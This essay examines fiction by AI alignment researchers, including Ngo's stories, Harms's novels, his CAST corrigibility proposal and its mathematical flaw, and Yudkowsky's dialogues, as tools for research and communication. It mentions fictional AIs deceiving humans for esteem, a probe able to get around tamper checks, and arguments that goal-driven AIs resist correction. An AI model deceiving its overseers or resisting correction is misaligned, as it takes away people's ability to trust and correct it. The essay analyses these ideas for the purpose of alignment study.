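# Fiction by AI alignment researchers as a way of thinking and of communicating

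## What fiction might do for alignment research, and the main objection

Several AI safety researchers also write stories and novels about AI. Their field, alignment, studies how to make AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Richard Ngo collected his short stories in *The Gentle Romance*. Max Harms wrote the *Crystal Society* trilogy and the novel *Red Heart*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, has published long fictional dialogues alongside his essays. The fiction often features a concept from alignment research called corrigibility, which is an AI's disposition to let its human overseers correct, change or shut it down, and to help them do so. People disagree about whether the stories are part of the research or only a way to communicate its results to a wider public.

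The dispute is easier to follow if we separate three uses of fiction: generating new ideas, testing whether ideas hold up, and communicating them to readers. Suppose a researcher writes a story about a corrigible AI that runs the pumps of a flood barrier. During a storm, the engineer on shift orders it to shut down, while her superior, on the phone, orders it to keep pumping. The researcher can't write the next line because her working definition of corrigibility doesn't settle whose order counts when two overseers disagree. Writing the story has generated a new question. She then tests a rule that the AI obeys the most recent order. The rule fails, because the engineers countermand each other every few seconds, the pumps start and stop, and neither engineer controls the barrier any more. When she publishes the story, it communicates the problem with "just make it obey" to a reader who would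 never open a technical paper.

Hardly anyone doubts that stories communicate. The claim that needs an argument is that writing them can also generate and test.

### Writing as a method

Uckelman (2024), a philosopher at Durham University, argues in *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology* that the process of writing fiction, as distinct from the finished story, is a method of doing philosophy. She mainly has short speculative fiction in mind.

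Her central premise is that a plot works as an argument. A typical philosophy paper sets out a problem, deals with objections and reaches a conclusion by permitted steps. In a short story, the characters need to resolve something, the protagonists act towards a resolution, the antagonists act against it, and the author must also reach the ending by permitted steps. Protagonist and antagonist are like arguments for and against, since the outcomes they want can't both happen.

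Uckelman holds that a step in a story is permitted when there is a reason for it. For every action, a reader can ask why the character did it, and the answer should be an argument whose premises are that character's motives, desires and goals. A villain who does harm because he is the villain fails this requirement, and so does a rescuer the author introduces at the moment of need. She points out that Tolkien sends Gandalf along with the Fellowship from the start instead of introducing him when the Balrog appears.

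The starting points, on the other hand, need no justification. Philosophers have to defend their assumptions, then the assumptions behind those, and Uckelman thinks many papers never really get started as a result. A fiction writer can simply stipulate the assumptions. Uckelman finds the same move in medieval logic, where an anonymous thirteenth-century author recommended conceding something impossible to see what follows. This is attractive for alignment research because an author can assume on the first page an AI that reliably wants to be correctable, which nobody knows how to build, and spend the rest of the story on what happens next.

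Events in a story happen to particular people. Uckelman's example is the veil of ignorance, the philosophical device of choosing a society's rules without knowing one's own place in it. Someone who tries to describe a world that runs on the veil, rather than just theorising about it, has to deal with the practicalities and with what the rules do to individual lives and relationships. She claims that writers reach some insights this way that they would otherwise have missed, though not that fiction is the only way to reach them.

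An obvious reply is that philosophers already have this method and call it the thought experiment. Uckelman answers with a model of thought experiments that she takes from the philosopher Sören Häggqvist. It has a scenario C, a theory T and a statement W:

- C is possible.
- If T is true, then W would hold in C.
- W would not hold in C.
- So T is false.

She says fiction has no such aim, because an author can work out the consequences of a premise without refuting anything. Thought experiments mostly supply counterexamples to universal claims, whereas a story gives positive knowledge of how a general fact affects individuals. The other differences she lists concern craft. A story has to be believable, its prose matters, its characters develop and it moves people. A thought experiment needs none of these, and jokes or pathos may spoil it.

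Most of this seems right, but it fits awkwardly with testing. The flood-barrier story tests a rule because it follows Häggqvist's pattern. T is the claim that obeying the latest order keeps the overseers in control, C is the storm with its two engineers, and W is their control of the barrier, which they lose. The quality of the prose and the characters' arcs add nothing to that refutation. But the craft may well help the author think of C. She needed people for her scene, and people quarrel, so she came across a case she had missed when using a tidy definition with only one overseer.

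The weak step in Uckelman's argument is from a coherent plot to knowledge about anything outside it. A valid argument from false premises can reach a false conclusion, and a story in which everyone acts for good reasons can still be wrong about the world. Uckelman raises this objection herself and gives two replies. The first is that a writer can still learn what would follow from a false starting point. The second is that human nature stays the same in an invented world, so what a writer learns there about people's reactions also applies to the real one. She also compares stories to the diagrams mathematicians draw while looking for a proof, which may be indispensable to the work but left out of the published paper.

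The comparison with diagrams is the better reply, but it is a large concession, because the mathematician still has to write the proof. The appeal to human nature is weaker when the main character is an AI. An author can check whether a frightened engineer would shout, because she has met frightened people. But alignment researchers are often still trying to find out whether an AI with a certain training would obey, stall or lie. She can look at how existing models behave, but for far more capable systems, her sense of what is "in character" comes from people and from other fiction.

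### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky calls this the fallacy of generalization from fictional evidence, which means drawing conclusions about the real world from statements that someone invented and selected for fiction. *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, an entry on LessWrong, the web forum where much discussion of alignment takes place, traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. Yudkowsky (2007) gives the full argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, where he complains that whenever he brings up advanced AI, people answer with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They don't believe the films, but he thinks the films damage their reasoning anyway.

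He starts by pointing out that storytelling and forecasting have different requirements. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: humanity going extinct suddenly, with no warning and no successor, may be much more probable than human heroes beating back an army of robots, but hardly any film shows it because it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

Correcting for known distortions of this kind would not be enough, because a readable story cannot present a probability distribution. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. Characters may be ignorant, but the author has to decide what the hero is carrying. The author therefore describes a single future, though an honest forecaster would often have to admit to not knowing what will happen.

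Yudkowsky treats the plot of *The Matrix* as a "100-bit proposition", meaning one possibility among 2^100, or roughly a thousand billion billion billion. Each bit of evidence halves the number of candidates, so 98 bits leave four, and two more would settle the matter. Nearly all the work therefore goes into finding the few possibilities that deserve attention. Someone who starts by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*, yes or no?" has skipped that work and is considering a candidate that a scriptwriter chose.

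Finally, the choice of candidate frames the discussion that follows. With *The Matrix* in mind, people ask who will win the war between humans and machines, rather than how many kinds of mind "artificial intelligence" could cover or how much depends on the conditions under which the first such minds arise. Yudkowsky compares this to journalists asking him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, as if those were the only options. He says people treat such films as something like a historical precedent, as though the events had really happened on another planet.

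This argument's claims about likelihood rest on the rule that the probability of A and B both being true can't exceed the probability of B being true. Judging a detailed story more probable than a vaguer claim it entails is the conjunction fallacy, and the error grows as the story gains detail. If a story of the future has ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are true is 0.8^10, or about 11%. With twenty such details, it is about 1%.

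The details in a decent plot depend on one another. If the opening premise is 80% likely and each of the nine later events follows from what came before with 95% probability, the whole story is about 50% likely. Uckelman's demand that every action have a reason therefore helps keep a detailed story probable, provided the reasons are true to the world. But adding an event still never makes the story more probable.

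Readers tend to feel the opposite, including those who forecast professionally. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, report an experiment with 115 participants in a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together. The two together could not be more probable than the suspension alone, yet their estimate was more than three times as high, apparently because the invasion supplied a story of how the suspension might come about.

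Another of their experiments bears directly on Uckelman's requirement that actions have reasons. Students at the University of British Columbia read about a Mr. P., a businessman with a smuggling conviction whom the police were investigating, and ranked several possible findings by probability. For half of the students, one finding was that he had killed an employee; for the other half, it was that he had killed an employee to prevent him from talking to the police. The version with the motive covers fewer cases, yet 50% of those who saw it ranked it above the possibility that Mr. P. was a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who saw the version without a motive. A writer who gives every act a plausible, non-obvious motive makes invented events feel likely in the same way. Uckelman's mark of good plotting is therefore no guide to truth, and it misleads unwary readers.

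Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* (September 2007) recommends splitting such packages up and asking how anyone knows each detail. If a futurist describes an arms race that begins when China breaks a treaty, the listener should ask why it is China. Support for one part of a story doesn't extend to the other parts just because they are told together.

### What the objection leaves standing

All of this counts against treating a story as evidence. Tversky and Kahneman warn against using scenarios as the main tool for estimating probabilities, but they allow that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible. Wei Dai drew a similar distinction in reply to Yudkowsky in the LessWrong post *Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight* (2010). He argued that fiction can give insight even where it gives little evidence, and that a main form of insight is a hypothesis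 that one had not considered but that deserves a non-negligible probability. Insight is useful to people because, unlike a perfect reasoner, they lack the time and computing power to work out every consequence of every assumption.

A commenter on that post answered that in a sane world such hypotheses would come from serious analysis of what could happen, not from asking which half-plausible setting would make an entertaining story. That is a fair objection to *The Terminator*, but a weaker one to a researcher writing her own fiction. The effect Yudkowsky calls most damaging, that other people's imaginings replace one's own, is a danger to audiences, while Uckelman's claim is about writers. The two arguments therefore conflict much less than they first appear to, although a writer can presumably be misled by her own story too.

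Authors can still use fiction to test rules, too, within limits. One possible case of failure refutes a rule that is supposed to hold in every case, whether the probability of that case is 11% or one in a million. That probability, which falls as the author adds detail, becomes relevant when someone asks how much the failure matters. If the designers claimed only that their rule usually works, a story about one failure tells them very little. A story in which a safety plan succeeds also deserves more suspicion than one in which it fails. Tversky and Kahneman note that scenarios make outcomes built from a chain of likely steps, such as a plan's success, seem more probable than equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure.

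A story also provides some evidence about its author. Yudkowsky describes catching himself insisting, in a discussion of a Vernor Vinge novel, that an enhanced character seemed unimpressive only because he was "crippled". The character doesn't exist, so he couldn't have been crippled. Vinge chose to write him that way, and the choice may or may not have reflected Vinge's best forecast. When the author is an alignment researcher, such choices might reflect expert judgement, but readers can't tell which ones do and which serve the plot unless the author tells them.

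### The dispute over *On Fleshling Safety*

In 2025 a reader raised the objection against Yudkowsky's own *On Fleshling Safety*, a dialogue of about 23,000 words that he told readers to take as nonfiction in a fictional frame. Two machine beings, Klurl and Trapaucius, argue about a planet that Trapaucius seeded with simple replicating chemistry long ago. The planet now has "fleshlings" who sharpen stones. Trapaucius is sure that they will never be dangerous and will naturally be "korrigible", willing to let their maker correct their goals. Klurl thinks Trapaucius is ruling out far too many possibilities. The planet is Earth, and the reader is meant to recognise human arguments about AI with the roles reversed. When the machines kidnap a woman to question her, she fools their lie detector.

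The commenter complained that Klurl keeps naming specific possibilities, such as fleshlings with nuclear weapons, that his arguments do little to support, and that these come true only because the author has put the real Earth at the end of the journey. He called this generalizing from fictional evidence. He added a parody in which one character worries that a random circuit will output the number 8,888,888,888. A friend gives silly reasons why it won't, the worrier rebuts them all, and the number comes up. Refuting bad arguments against an outcome is not evidence for it, and neither is the outcome happening in a story.

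Another reader defended the dialogue, arguing that Klurl makes no specific prediction and claims only that Trapaucius is overconfident, so any outcome that might happen can serve as an example. He added that examples from real history are safer because nobody can object that they are impossible. He also proposed a test of fairness, by which a story where someone prays and then wins the lottery is misleading because most people who pray don't win, while a story where someone takes a woodworking class and then builds a table is fair because that is roughly how such classes go. He therefore thought the disagreement was about what the world is like, not about how to use stories. The critic rejected this, replying that readers take the outcome of such a dialogue as an illustration of its arguments. The defender granted that some might come away thinking the future is more predictable than Yudkowsky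 intended to suggest.

Each of them seems right about a different use. As a test of Trapaucius's claim that fleshlings could not be dangerous, the dialogue needs only a possible counterexample, and humanity is an excellent one. As communication, it also makes Klurl's general outlook feel confirmed, because he keeps guessing correctly, but Yudkowsky arranged for him to do so. The ending shows how little the story's events can settle. A hidden safeguard in Klurl and Trapaucius's civilisation destroys the Earth just before humans can build a superintelligence. One reader noticed that this vindicates an argument Klurl had dismissed, that some filter had always kept their reality safe.

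Another comment concerned how well the dialogue represents the opposing side. Trapaucius believes that korrigibility is the natural way for any mind to think. The commenter wrote that people who are fairly relaxed about current AI models mostly believe instead that training on human text gives a model a usable concept of following instructions, and that further training can then pick out that concept. The dialogue has no character who holds this view. Uckelman likens stock characters in fiction to straw men in philosophy, and the likeness is exact here, because leaving out such a character also leaves the view out of the argument.

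## Richard Ngo's short stories

Richard Ngo had worked on AI safety for several years before he began writing these stories in mid-2023. He started as a research engineer at DeepMind, left for a year of a philosophy PhD at Cambridge, and then joined OpenAI's governance team as a futurist, a role that CEO Sam Altman wanted to fill. He told the podcast Manifold that he has pursued the same questions since DeepMind, including what people mean by artificial general intelligence and the basis for arguments that it threatens humanity. He co-wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann. A conference chair rejected the paper as too speculative, although the reviewers liked it.

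*The Gentle Romance*, which Encour Press published in December 2025, collects 22 of the stories. Ngo said in *Book Announcement* (November 2025) that he wrote three of them for the book and revised most of the others from stories he had posted online. The stories are all about people struggling to hold on to their identities while technology changes radically.

In the introduction to *Stories*, an online collection, Ngo says he writes fiction because it "forces concreteness" about both the future itself and how people or AIs experience it. To write a story about humans gradually merging with AI, for example, an author has to decide what a character buys first and why he comes back for more, details that an essay could leave out.

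Ngo sorts his fiction into three kinds. His traditional short stories are mostly about the human side of the future. His vignettes (a term he uses loosely for any short sketch) and fables explore an idea more directly. In what he calls "AI autofiction", a future AI describes the world from its own point of view, usually for readers with more technical knowledge.

### A fable about refusing help

In Aesop's fable, a grasshopper who sang all summer begs for food in winter, and the ants turn it away. Ngo's *The ants and the grasshopper*, posted on LessWrong in June 2023, retells the fable about a dozen times. In the first retelling, the ants refuse out of disgust. In the next, they refuse because charity would reward procrastination, and they go back to work rather proud of their cleverness.

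In a longer version, the grasshopper has lost its stores to a flood, so the ants feed it. Word spreads, and frauds apply for food too. The ants set up a vetting system, and other creatures pool their food in storehouses that can handle the paperwork. Several storehouses fail in the same year, and the ants end up as regulators who no longer grow anything. After the words "And therefore", the reader learns that the ants have been telling the grasshopper this history as their reason for giving it nothing.

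This is a good joke about arguing from stories, because the ants reason by plausible steps to the conclusion that suits them. An essay on the bad incentives that charity creates might make the same argument seriously, but in the story the reader also sees who gains from believing it.

In the next version, one ant brushes past the grasshopper and offers to bring it food at dusk, saying, "We can preserve the law and still forgive the deviation." Ngo had moved this line earlier in the text. A reader argued that it belonged after the bureaucracy, where it means that an individual with local knowledge can still be kind inside a system that has to be strict. Ngo thought about it on and off for several years, agreed and moved it back, which changed what the fable claims.

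The last versions take place in the far future. The ants are now self-replicating probes racing to claim galaxies, and the grasshopper is a remnant of the humans who preferred laughter and love to the race. The ants have no pity to appeal to, so the grasshopper offers a trade. It will help them harvest its energy reserves slightly faster and let them record every small computational shortcut in its mind. In exchange, they will store the mind in compressed form until their expansion reaches physical limits, then run it again on "a fragment of a fragment" of a supercomputer.

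To write a story about the idea that humans might keep a place among far stronger AIs by trading with them, Ngo had to decide what the human has to sell (almost nothing), how much it gets in return, and when. He is much less specific about why the ants would keep their side of the bargain. The two parties trade "under timeless decision-theoretic protocols", which alludes to a theory on which some agents have reason to honour a deal even after they have got what they wanted. Whether such a deal would hold is the hardest part of the claim, and the story is as vague about it as most essays would be.

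One reviewer on LessWrong wrote that people can think through what a decision rule implies in hard cases and still not know how it feels to carry it out, and valued the fable because fiction can make that gap tangible. Another writer responded to Ngo with more variants in *A few more ants and grasshoppers*, which draws on ecological economics and begins in an "ant-made winter". The single word "ant-made" shifts the blame for the cold to the ants, so fables are better suited to expressing a view than to settling one.

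### A probe with numbers in it

Ngo recommends starting his AI autofiction with *Succession*. Its narrator is a probe weighing a few hundred kilograms that posthumans launched toward another galaxy tens of millions of years ago. The probe lands on a rocky planet, copies itself for half a century and then builds industry. Its biggest project is a telescope for receiving software that was too large to carry, including a more intelligent version of its own mind. The new version takes apart the planet's solar system to launch more probes.

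When a signal arrives from aliens, the narrator installs another upgrade and feels its motivations shift towards preparing for them. A later version negotiates with the aliens. Each civilisation will eventually fill a vast territory with beings who live well by its own values, so even a slight shift in one side's values towards the other's is worth a great deal to both. In the end, the narrator understands too little of the work to contribute. It acquires a personality and becomes a celebrity who tells the story of first contact.

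Plenty of people have argued that an advanced civilisation could spread between galaxies at close to the speed of light. Ngo's probe has to choose how close to that speed to fly. It needs half a billion kilograms of antimatter to slow down each kilogram of probe at the far end, and collisions with debris destroy more than 99% of the probes it sends. Flying slower by 0.0001 of the speed of light would halve the energy needed for each launch, but the probe would arrive about 5,000 years later over a distance of 50 million light-years. The narrator thinks the energy saved isn't worth the delay.

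Because the story is this specific, readers could check it. One doubted that the software would be too large to carry, given how much data DNA packs into a gram. Ngo did the sum. With a billion kilograms of fuel per kilogram of cargo, and a hundred probes launched for each one that arrives, delivering a gram takes

10⁹ × 100 × 0.001 kg = 100 million kg of antimatter.

That is still a small part of the cost of a probe, and on reflection he thought the telescope was probably a mistake. But the telescope is how the aliens are detected in the story, so he wasn't sure how to remove it. This is the conflict between storytelling and forecasting that Yudkowsky complained about. Another reader justified the telescope by suggesting that it could also receive better strategies that the posthumans discovered after the launch, and this became the official explanation.

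Another reader noticed that the civilisation does a huge amount of computing but no experiments. Ngo called this partly deliberate and partly a blind spot, and said he should have included what the probes learn from settling each new solar system. So *Succession* helped test a view of the future, though readers did most of the testing, which they could do because Ngo had described that future in detail.

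Readers scrutinized the story's engineering more than its treatment of alignment. The posthumans keep control of their probes across millions of light-years by broadcasting new minds to them, and each version obediently installs a successor with different goals. One reader admired this as a way to stop probes from drifting away from their makers. It works only if every version accepts its replacement, which Ngo assumes. He explains in more detail how strangers might trust each other. The narrator builds the computers for the negotiation from the aliens' blueprints so that the aliens can detect tampering. It admits that with more time it could have found a way around their precautions.

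### The man with the glasses

*The Gentle Romance* (January 2025), the title story of Ngo's collection, follows a lonely programmer who owns augmented reality glasses but doesn't want to switch on their AI assistant. When he finally does, he and the assistant argue about the future. The assistant predicts that he will become posthuman and will look back and love his present self, and he tells it that it is making things up.

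The protagonist learns to read a language of images that his glasses project beside whatever he looks at. Then he subscribes to a service that predicts what he would think after longer reflection, and he calls its voice his meta-self. Brain scanners sharpen the predictions and show him his own fears. He makes friends and falls in love with a woman called Elena. Later he runs copies of parts of his mind in the cloud, but worries that they may fear being shut down. He gets a surgical implant that can write to his brain so that their memories can survive in him.

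He and Elena marry, give up their bodies and merge into one person, who has three virtual children and joins a hivemind. When its members can't agree on whether to settle other stars, the hivemind splits up so that each can choose. Alone in his head for the first time in decades, he remembers the cynical young man with the glasses and loves him.

Ngo claims, roughly, that someone could become a being we would hardly recognise through a series of steps that he endorses one at a time, and still be himself at the end. The story supplies the steps and the motives, some of them surprising. The man accepts the most invasive technology out of concern for his copies, not ambition. His meta-self calls him an idiot because he talks to himself that way. After he spends a few days recording only gentle messages, the voice becomes kinder, and he finds it easier to be kind to himself. An AI that imitates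 a person could change him in this way, and could just as easily make him harsher on himself.

The world around him is much less specific. Once AIs write better code than he does, he spends his working days asking users what problems they want to solve. A LessWrong reader asked why AIs that understand people so well couldn't do this too. The reader also asked which alignment or legal arrangement could lead to such a future, and what had happened to the AIs by the end, when they seem to have vanished except perhaps as members of the hivemind.

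The story hints that as AIs take over the coding, the slow part of the man's job becomes dealing with people, because it is hard to know what users care about and teams get stuck in negotiations. But his meta-self already goes to meetings and makes decisions for him, which makes the reader's question harder to answer. Ngo didn't answer it directly. The reader then found a remark by someone who had interviewed Ngo, saying that he wasn't attached to the unrealistic parts of his stories and didn't claim that their ideas would come true. The reader concluded that the questions had no answers.

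Ngo did reply to another reader, who disliked his image of two minds intertwining like the roots of two trees. The reader objected that real trees kill each other competing for light and water, and wondered which of the couple had "spiritually died". Ngo answered that people can gain enormously from symbiosis if they are careful and skilful enough. He said that very few are at present, and that he wanted to convey what it looks like when AI provides most of the skill.

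That reply makes the claim conditional, and the story assumes the condition is met. Alignment has worked, nobody uses the man's brain data against him, and competition never forces him to move faster. One reader thought that merged humans would lose out to AIs unless something slowed AI development considerably. This problem doesn't arise in the plot because Ngo left out the competitors. The assistant's prediction comes true in the last lines, but only because Ngo wrote them that way, just as Yudkowsky arranged for Klurl to keep guessing right.

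The way Ngo wrote the story also left little room for a test. He says he usually starts without a plot and sees what happens, which could well produce surprises. This time he knew roughly where he was going, because Marc Stiegler's older story *The Gentle Seduction* had inspired him. Much of the concreteness came from a friend, who left about fifty comments on the draft that just said "like what?" Ngo found them extremely valuable, but they almost made him give up, and he took about a year to work through most of them. He also says the stories he finds easiest and most exciting to write tend to be his most abstract. So fiction alone didn't force him to be concrete. He needed the friend's comments, and the same comments on an essay might have had much the same effect.

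The story could show whether readers would accept each step, and they disagreed. Some thought the man becomes a puppet of his AI, and several were horrified by the hospital scene in which he and Elena let their bodies die. A defender replied that the characters have time to reflect before each change and that the pressure to keep up with others is mild, though he expected much worse versions by default. The scene can't answer the underlying question of whether a gradual upload preserves a person. Ngo writes that the man "barely feels the transition", but he could write the same about a copy that merely remembered being the man. Ngo was more careful about his own case when Manifold asked whether he would use a teleporter, saying he would wait for one that didn't destroy the original.

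*The Gentle Romance* is therefore mainly a picture of how one good future might feel to someone living in it. Ngo doesn't seem to have promised realistic extrapolation, which Max Harms makes a rule of his own fiction.

### Between the stories and the research

In a note under *Succession*, Ngo wrote that his work on modelling far-future expansion strategies had partly inspired the story, and he invited readers to collaborate on it.

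The only signs that Ngo's fiction has influenced his research are resemblances between the two. The man in *The Gentle Romance* hears his drives to be respected, to be good and to be desired as separate voices, and he recovers by helping them work together. Ngo's current research treats intelligent agents as groups of subagents with different goals, which form alliances and get into conflicts. He told Manifold that this view helps him predict why he procrastinates instead of going to bed, and that he hopes it will give researchers who examine the insides of neural networks a better idea of what to look for.

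Ngo had drafted most of the story about a year before it came out, so he could have taken the idea from the fiction into his research. But in his note to the story he credits Richard Schwartz, who developed a psychotherapy that treats the mind as a family of parts. The story and the research may well both draw on that therapy.

Ngo also says that he explores what an identity is in both the book and his research, and that many of the stories extrapolate legal systems, economies and relationships into strange futures. In *The Biggest Short*, for example, two traders make a fortune by buying and selling reputations. But he doesn't mention, in his story notes or the interview, any idea that he found while writing a story and then used in his non-fiction. He says that good research starts from vague concepts and gradually makes them formal, and he doesn't list fiction among the ways to do this.

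### Two readers of the collection

The technology writer Kevin Kelly recommended the book in Recommendo's *Rewarding sci-fi book*. He found more insights per page than in any other book he had read for a long while, and he praised its technically plausible scenarios and consistent worlds. Deane Barker knew of that recommendation, but he writes in his website review, *The Gentle Romance*, that he gave up about three-quarters of the way through. He thought he might have understood one story, about a worker who abuses his AI agents.

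Barker felt that Ngo tells readers as little as possible and leaves them to work out the rest. If so, the stories' concreteness mostly benefits the writer. Ngo may have settled every detail for himself, but a reader who can't reconstruct those details is left with something vaguer than an essay. Kelly grew up on classic science fiction anthologies and presumably has more practice at filling in what a story leaves out. He praises the stories' insights but doesn't name any, so this is weak evidence that the stories teach anything about AI in particular.

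Ngo doubts that the short story has much of a future. He still had several in progress when he announced the book, but he expects that static text will soon stop being the best way to tell stories, and he wants to work out what could replace it. He didn't say what that might be. If readers could question a story while reading it, its author would need to know details such as why a character still has a job.

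## Max Harms's novels and his case for persuading through fiction

Max Harms has been a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, since 2017. In 2016 he published *Crystal Society*, the first novel of a trilogy he began in 2014. In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he compared the novel to the film *Inside Out*, with an android in place of the little girl. Humans load an AI onto a crystal that works as a supercomputer. Without the humans knowing, the AI splits into several competing AIs inside the same robot. One tries to be as creative as possible and another as persuasive as possible. The narrator, Face, wants as much esteem and respect from humans as she can get, so she often deceives them.

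When Harms started the book, people who thought about AI risk commonly expected that the first AI to pull ahead would take over and be the only one that mattered, which they called a singleton. Harms asked what would happen if there were several. He still thinks a singleton is plausible, but he points out that many models now compete and the leading labs are nearly even. The novel only loosely anticipated this, since its AIs share a body and don't belong to rival companies. But it shows one way to find a question through fiction, by dropping a common assumption and seeing what the characters do. Yudkowsky put the series in "a very tiny subset of AI stories that are not bloody stupid".

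### CAST and the scenes with Cora

In June 2024 Harms published a proposal called "Corrigibility as Singular Target", or CAST, which *0. CAST* summarises (Harms, 2024). AI companies currently train their models towards a mixture of goals, such as being helpful, honest and harmless. Harms would train an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal. He argues that an AI with any other goal has a motive to resist correction, because it will achieve less of that goal if someone changes it. A purely corrigible AI would have no such motive. If training made an AI only nearly corrigible, it might help its principal (the person or group it answers to) find the remaining faults. Harms compared this to a basin that draws in whatever lands near the centre. He also wrote that power and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal, which could pull the AI away from corrigibility, and he didn't know which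 effect would be stronger.

Corrigibility in this sense is more than obedience. Harms gave 80,000 Hours the example of a principal who orders an AI to shut down, unaware that a spy in the server room is about to tamper with it. An obedient AI would just shut down, but a corrigible one would warn the principal about the spy before shutting down.

The second part of Harms's technical sequence consists largely of examples like this, in short invented scenes with a purely corrigible AI called Cora and her principal, Prince. In one, Cora finds a candle burning in an empty room. She blows it out because Prince can relight it if he wants to, whereas nobody can bring back the burnt wax, and she tells him in case he had a reason for leaving it lit. In another, Prince asks for pictures of cats. Cora realises that she could draw more of them if she built a factory, but she decides against it because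 a factory would be hard to undo, and Prince can always tell her if he wants one.

Some scenes show the drawbacks of corrigibility. In one, Prince sets up an automated test in which Cora has to break into a computer, but the computer doesn't respond. She could get in by hacking the machine that launches it, and she thinks it 80% likely that Prince wanted to see whether she would find this solution. She can't ask him, so she hands in a report about her uncertainty and fails the test. Harms added this scene in a comment after publishing the others, so he was apparently still finding cases that his list had missed.

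A LessWrong curator who disagreed with much of the sequence still thought this list of examples defined corrigible behaviour better than any definition he had seen. Fiction is modestly useful to research here because people who argue about corrigibility need to know whether they mean the same thing, and the candle example gives them a specific case to agree or disagree about.

A critic replied that the scenes explain why each behaviour is useful but don't show that the behaviours belong to a single concept. This is a serious problem for CAST, because if corrigibility is a bundle of separate habits, training for it means training for several goals at once, which Harms warns against. Harms partly agreed. He expects that an AI trained on such a collection would first memorise particular responses, then learn a jumble of aims, and only with luck arrive at the single idea behind them.

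More scenes by Harms can't settle whether corrigibility is a coherent concept, because he already has the concept in mind when he writes them. He has suggested a better test to 80,000 Hours. Researchers could give ordinary people a short description of corrigibility and ask how they would act in various situations if they were trying to be corrigible. If the answers varied widely, he would take that as evidence that there is no coherent concept. The scenes would serve as the questions in such a test.

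### *Red Heart*

*Red Heart* (2025) puts a CAST agent in a spy thriller. In its slightly altered present, the Chinese government became convinced in the late 2010s that human-level general AI was coming, and has secretly spent heavily on building it. The hero, Chen Bai, is an American spy inside the project, where his official job is to make sure the AI has the right values. Harms started with an American project and a Chinese spy, but that setup bored him because it was too much like his daily life in the Bay Area, so he swapped the countries.

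He told 80,000 Hours that the book was partly meant to introduce people to his ideas and partly an attempt to "think hard and envision what it would actually be like". His rule is to put everything that makes the story compelling into the premise, then extrapolate as realistically as possible, without bending events to serve the plot. He says the book's premise is unrealistic, because he doesn't believe the Chinese government cares enough about AI safety to build a CAST agent.

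Harms's rule suits claims about what would happen if such an AI existed. If corrigibility led to something absurd in the plot, he would have to write it or break the rule. But the book can't show that anyone could train such an AI, because its premise assumes that one exists. More than one continuation can also be realistic, so Harms still has to choose, like Yudkowsky's parodied novelist. And he bases the behaviour of the AI, Yunna, on his own idea of corrigibility, so her good behaviour can't confirm that the idea is right.

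One reviewer, an AI safety researcher and a friend of Harms, found Yunna believable, but largely because she is so much like a human. This praise is a little awkward because Harms complains that the AI in most recent fiction acts like a weird human. The reviewer also wanted to see more of the transition from something like ChatGPT to Yunna, which is the difficult part for CAST. Yunna is already coherent and generally intelligent when the reader meets her.

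The novel can't have been the source of the proposal, which came first, but it could add a world for the proposal to operate in, with rival governments and officials who want different things. The overview of CAST had already warned that a corrigible AI is extremely vulnerable to misuse and must answer only to wise representatives. It left open who they should be, and the novel's secret project, full of bosses, trainers and party officials, is a good setting for exploring that question. But a reviewer who read the book mainly for its treatment of corrigibility called its handling of several principals "frustratingly brief". He thought it raised crucial questions and then implied, without much justification, that we might have to give up on letting large numbers of people influence the leading AI. He also thought the book had too little detail to replace the technical writing.

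*Red Heart* could therefore have tested the definition, as the flood-barrier story does with its two engineers. Judging from the review, Harms seems to have found the problem without exploring it much further.

### What exposed the flaws in CAST

In November 2025, with the novel already out, Harms published a post about serious flaws in CAST. The worst was in his mathematics. He had tried to define a principal's power, so that an AI could act corrigibly by maximising it. Roughly, he took a set of values that the principal might have and asked how good the world would be, by those values, if the principal acted on them. He then subtracted how good it would be, by the same values, if the principal acted on a different set. If we assume that actions reveal the values behind them, the formula becomes

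power = E[ v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′)) ]

Here v and v′ are sets of values drawn at random, and E is the average over many draws. The function f gives the world the AI brings about. Its first input is what the principal really values, and its second is what the principal's actions suggest they value. Harms expected an AI that maximised this quantity to act on the values that people's actions suggested.

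A toy case with invented numbers shows why it wouldn't. Suppose the principal wants either tea or coffee, with equal probability. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong drink is worth 0, and a ruined world is worth −10. An AI that always serves what the principal asks for scores 0 when the two draws are the same and 1 − 0 = 1 when they differ, so it averages 0.5. A second AI serves the requested drink only if the principal secretly wants the other one, and ruins the world if the request is sincere. It also scores 0 when the draws are the same, because the formula subtracts −10 from −10. When they differ, it scores 1 − (−10) = 11, so it averages 5.5. An AI that maximised the formula would therefore choose the second policy, which would usually ruin the world because people usually ask for the drink they want.

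Harms found the error while working through a toy problem at another researcher's request. None of the researchers who had read his work seems to have noticed it, though he says few had checked the mathematics. The overview now includes a note that the formalism "failed catastrophically".

His other two criticisms came out of conversations, particularly with Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher who argued against him in *AI Corrigibility Debate* (November 2025). Gillen persuaded him that the image of a basin makes the plan look easier than it is. An AI may behave almost corrigibly but have a design that small adjustments can never make fully corrigible. Harms also now expects developers to run out of visible faults long before they have removed the real ones. An engineer who stops an engine's grinding noise can run the engine to check that the underlying problem is gone, but a full trial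 of a superintelligence might be irreversible.

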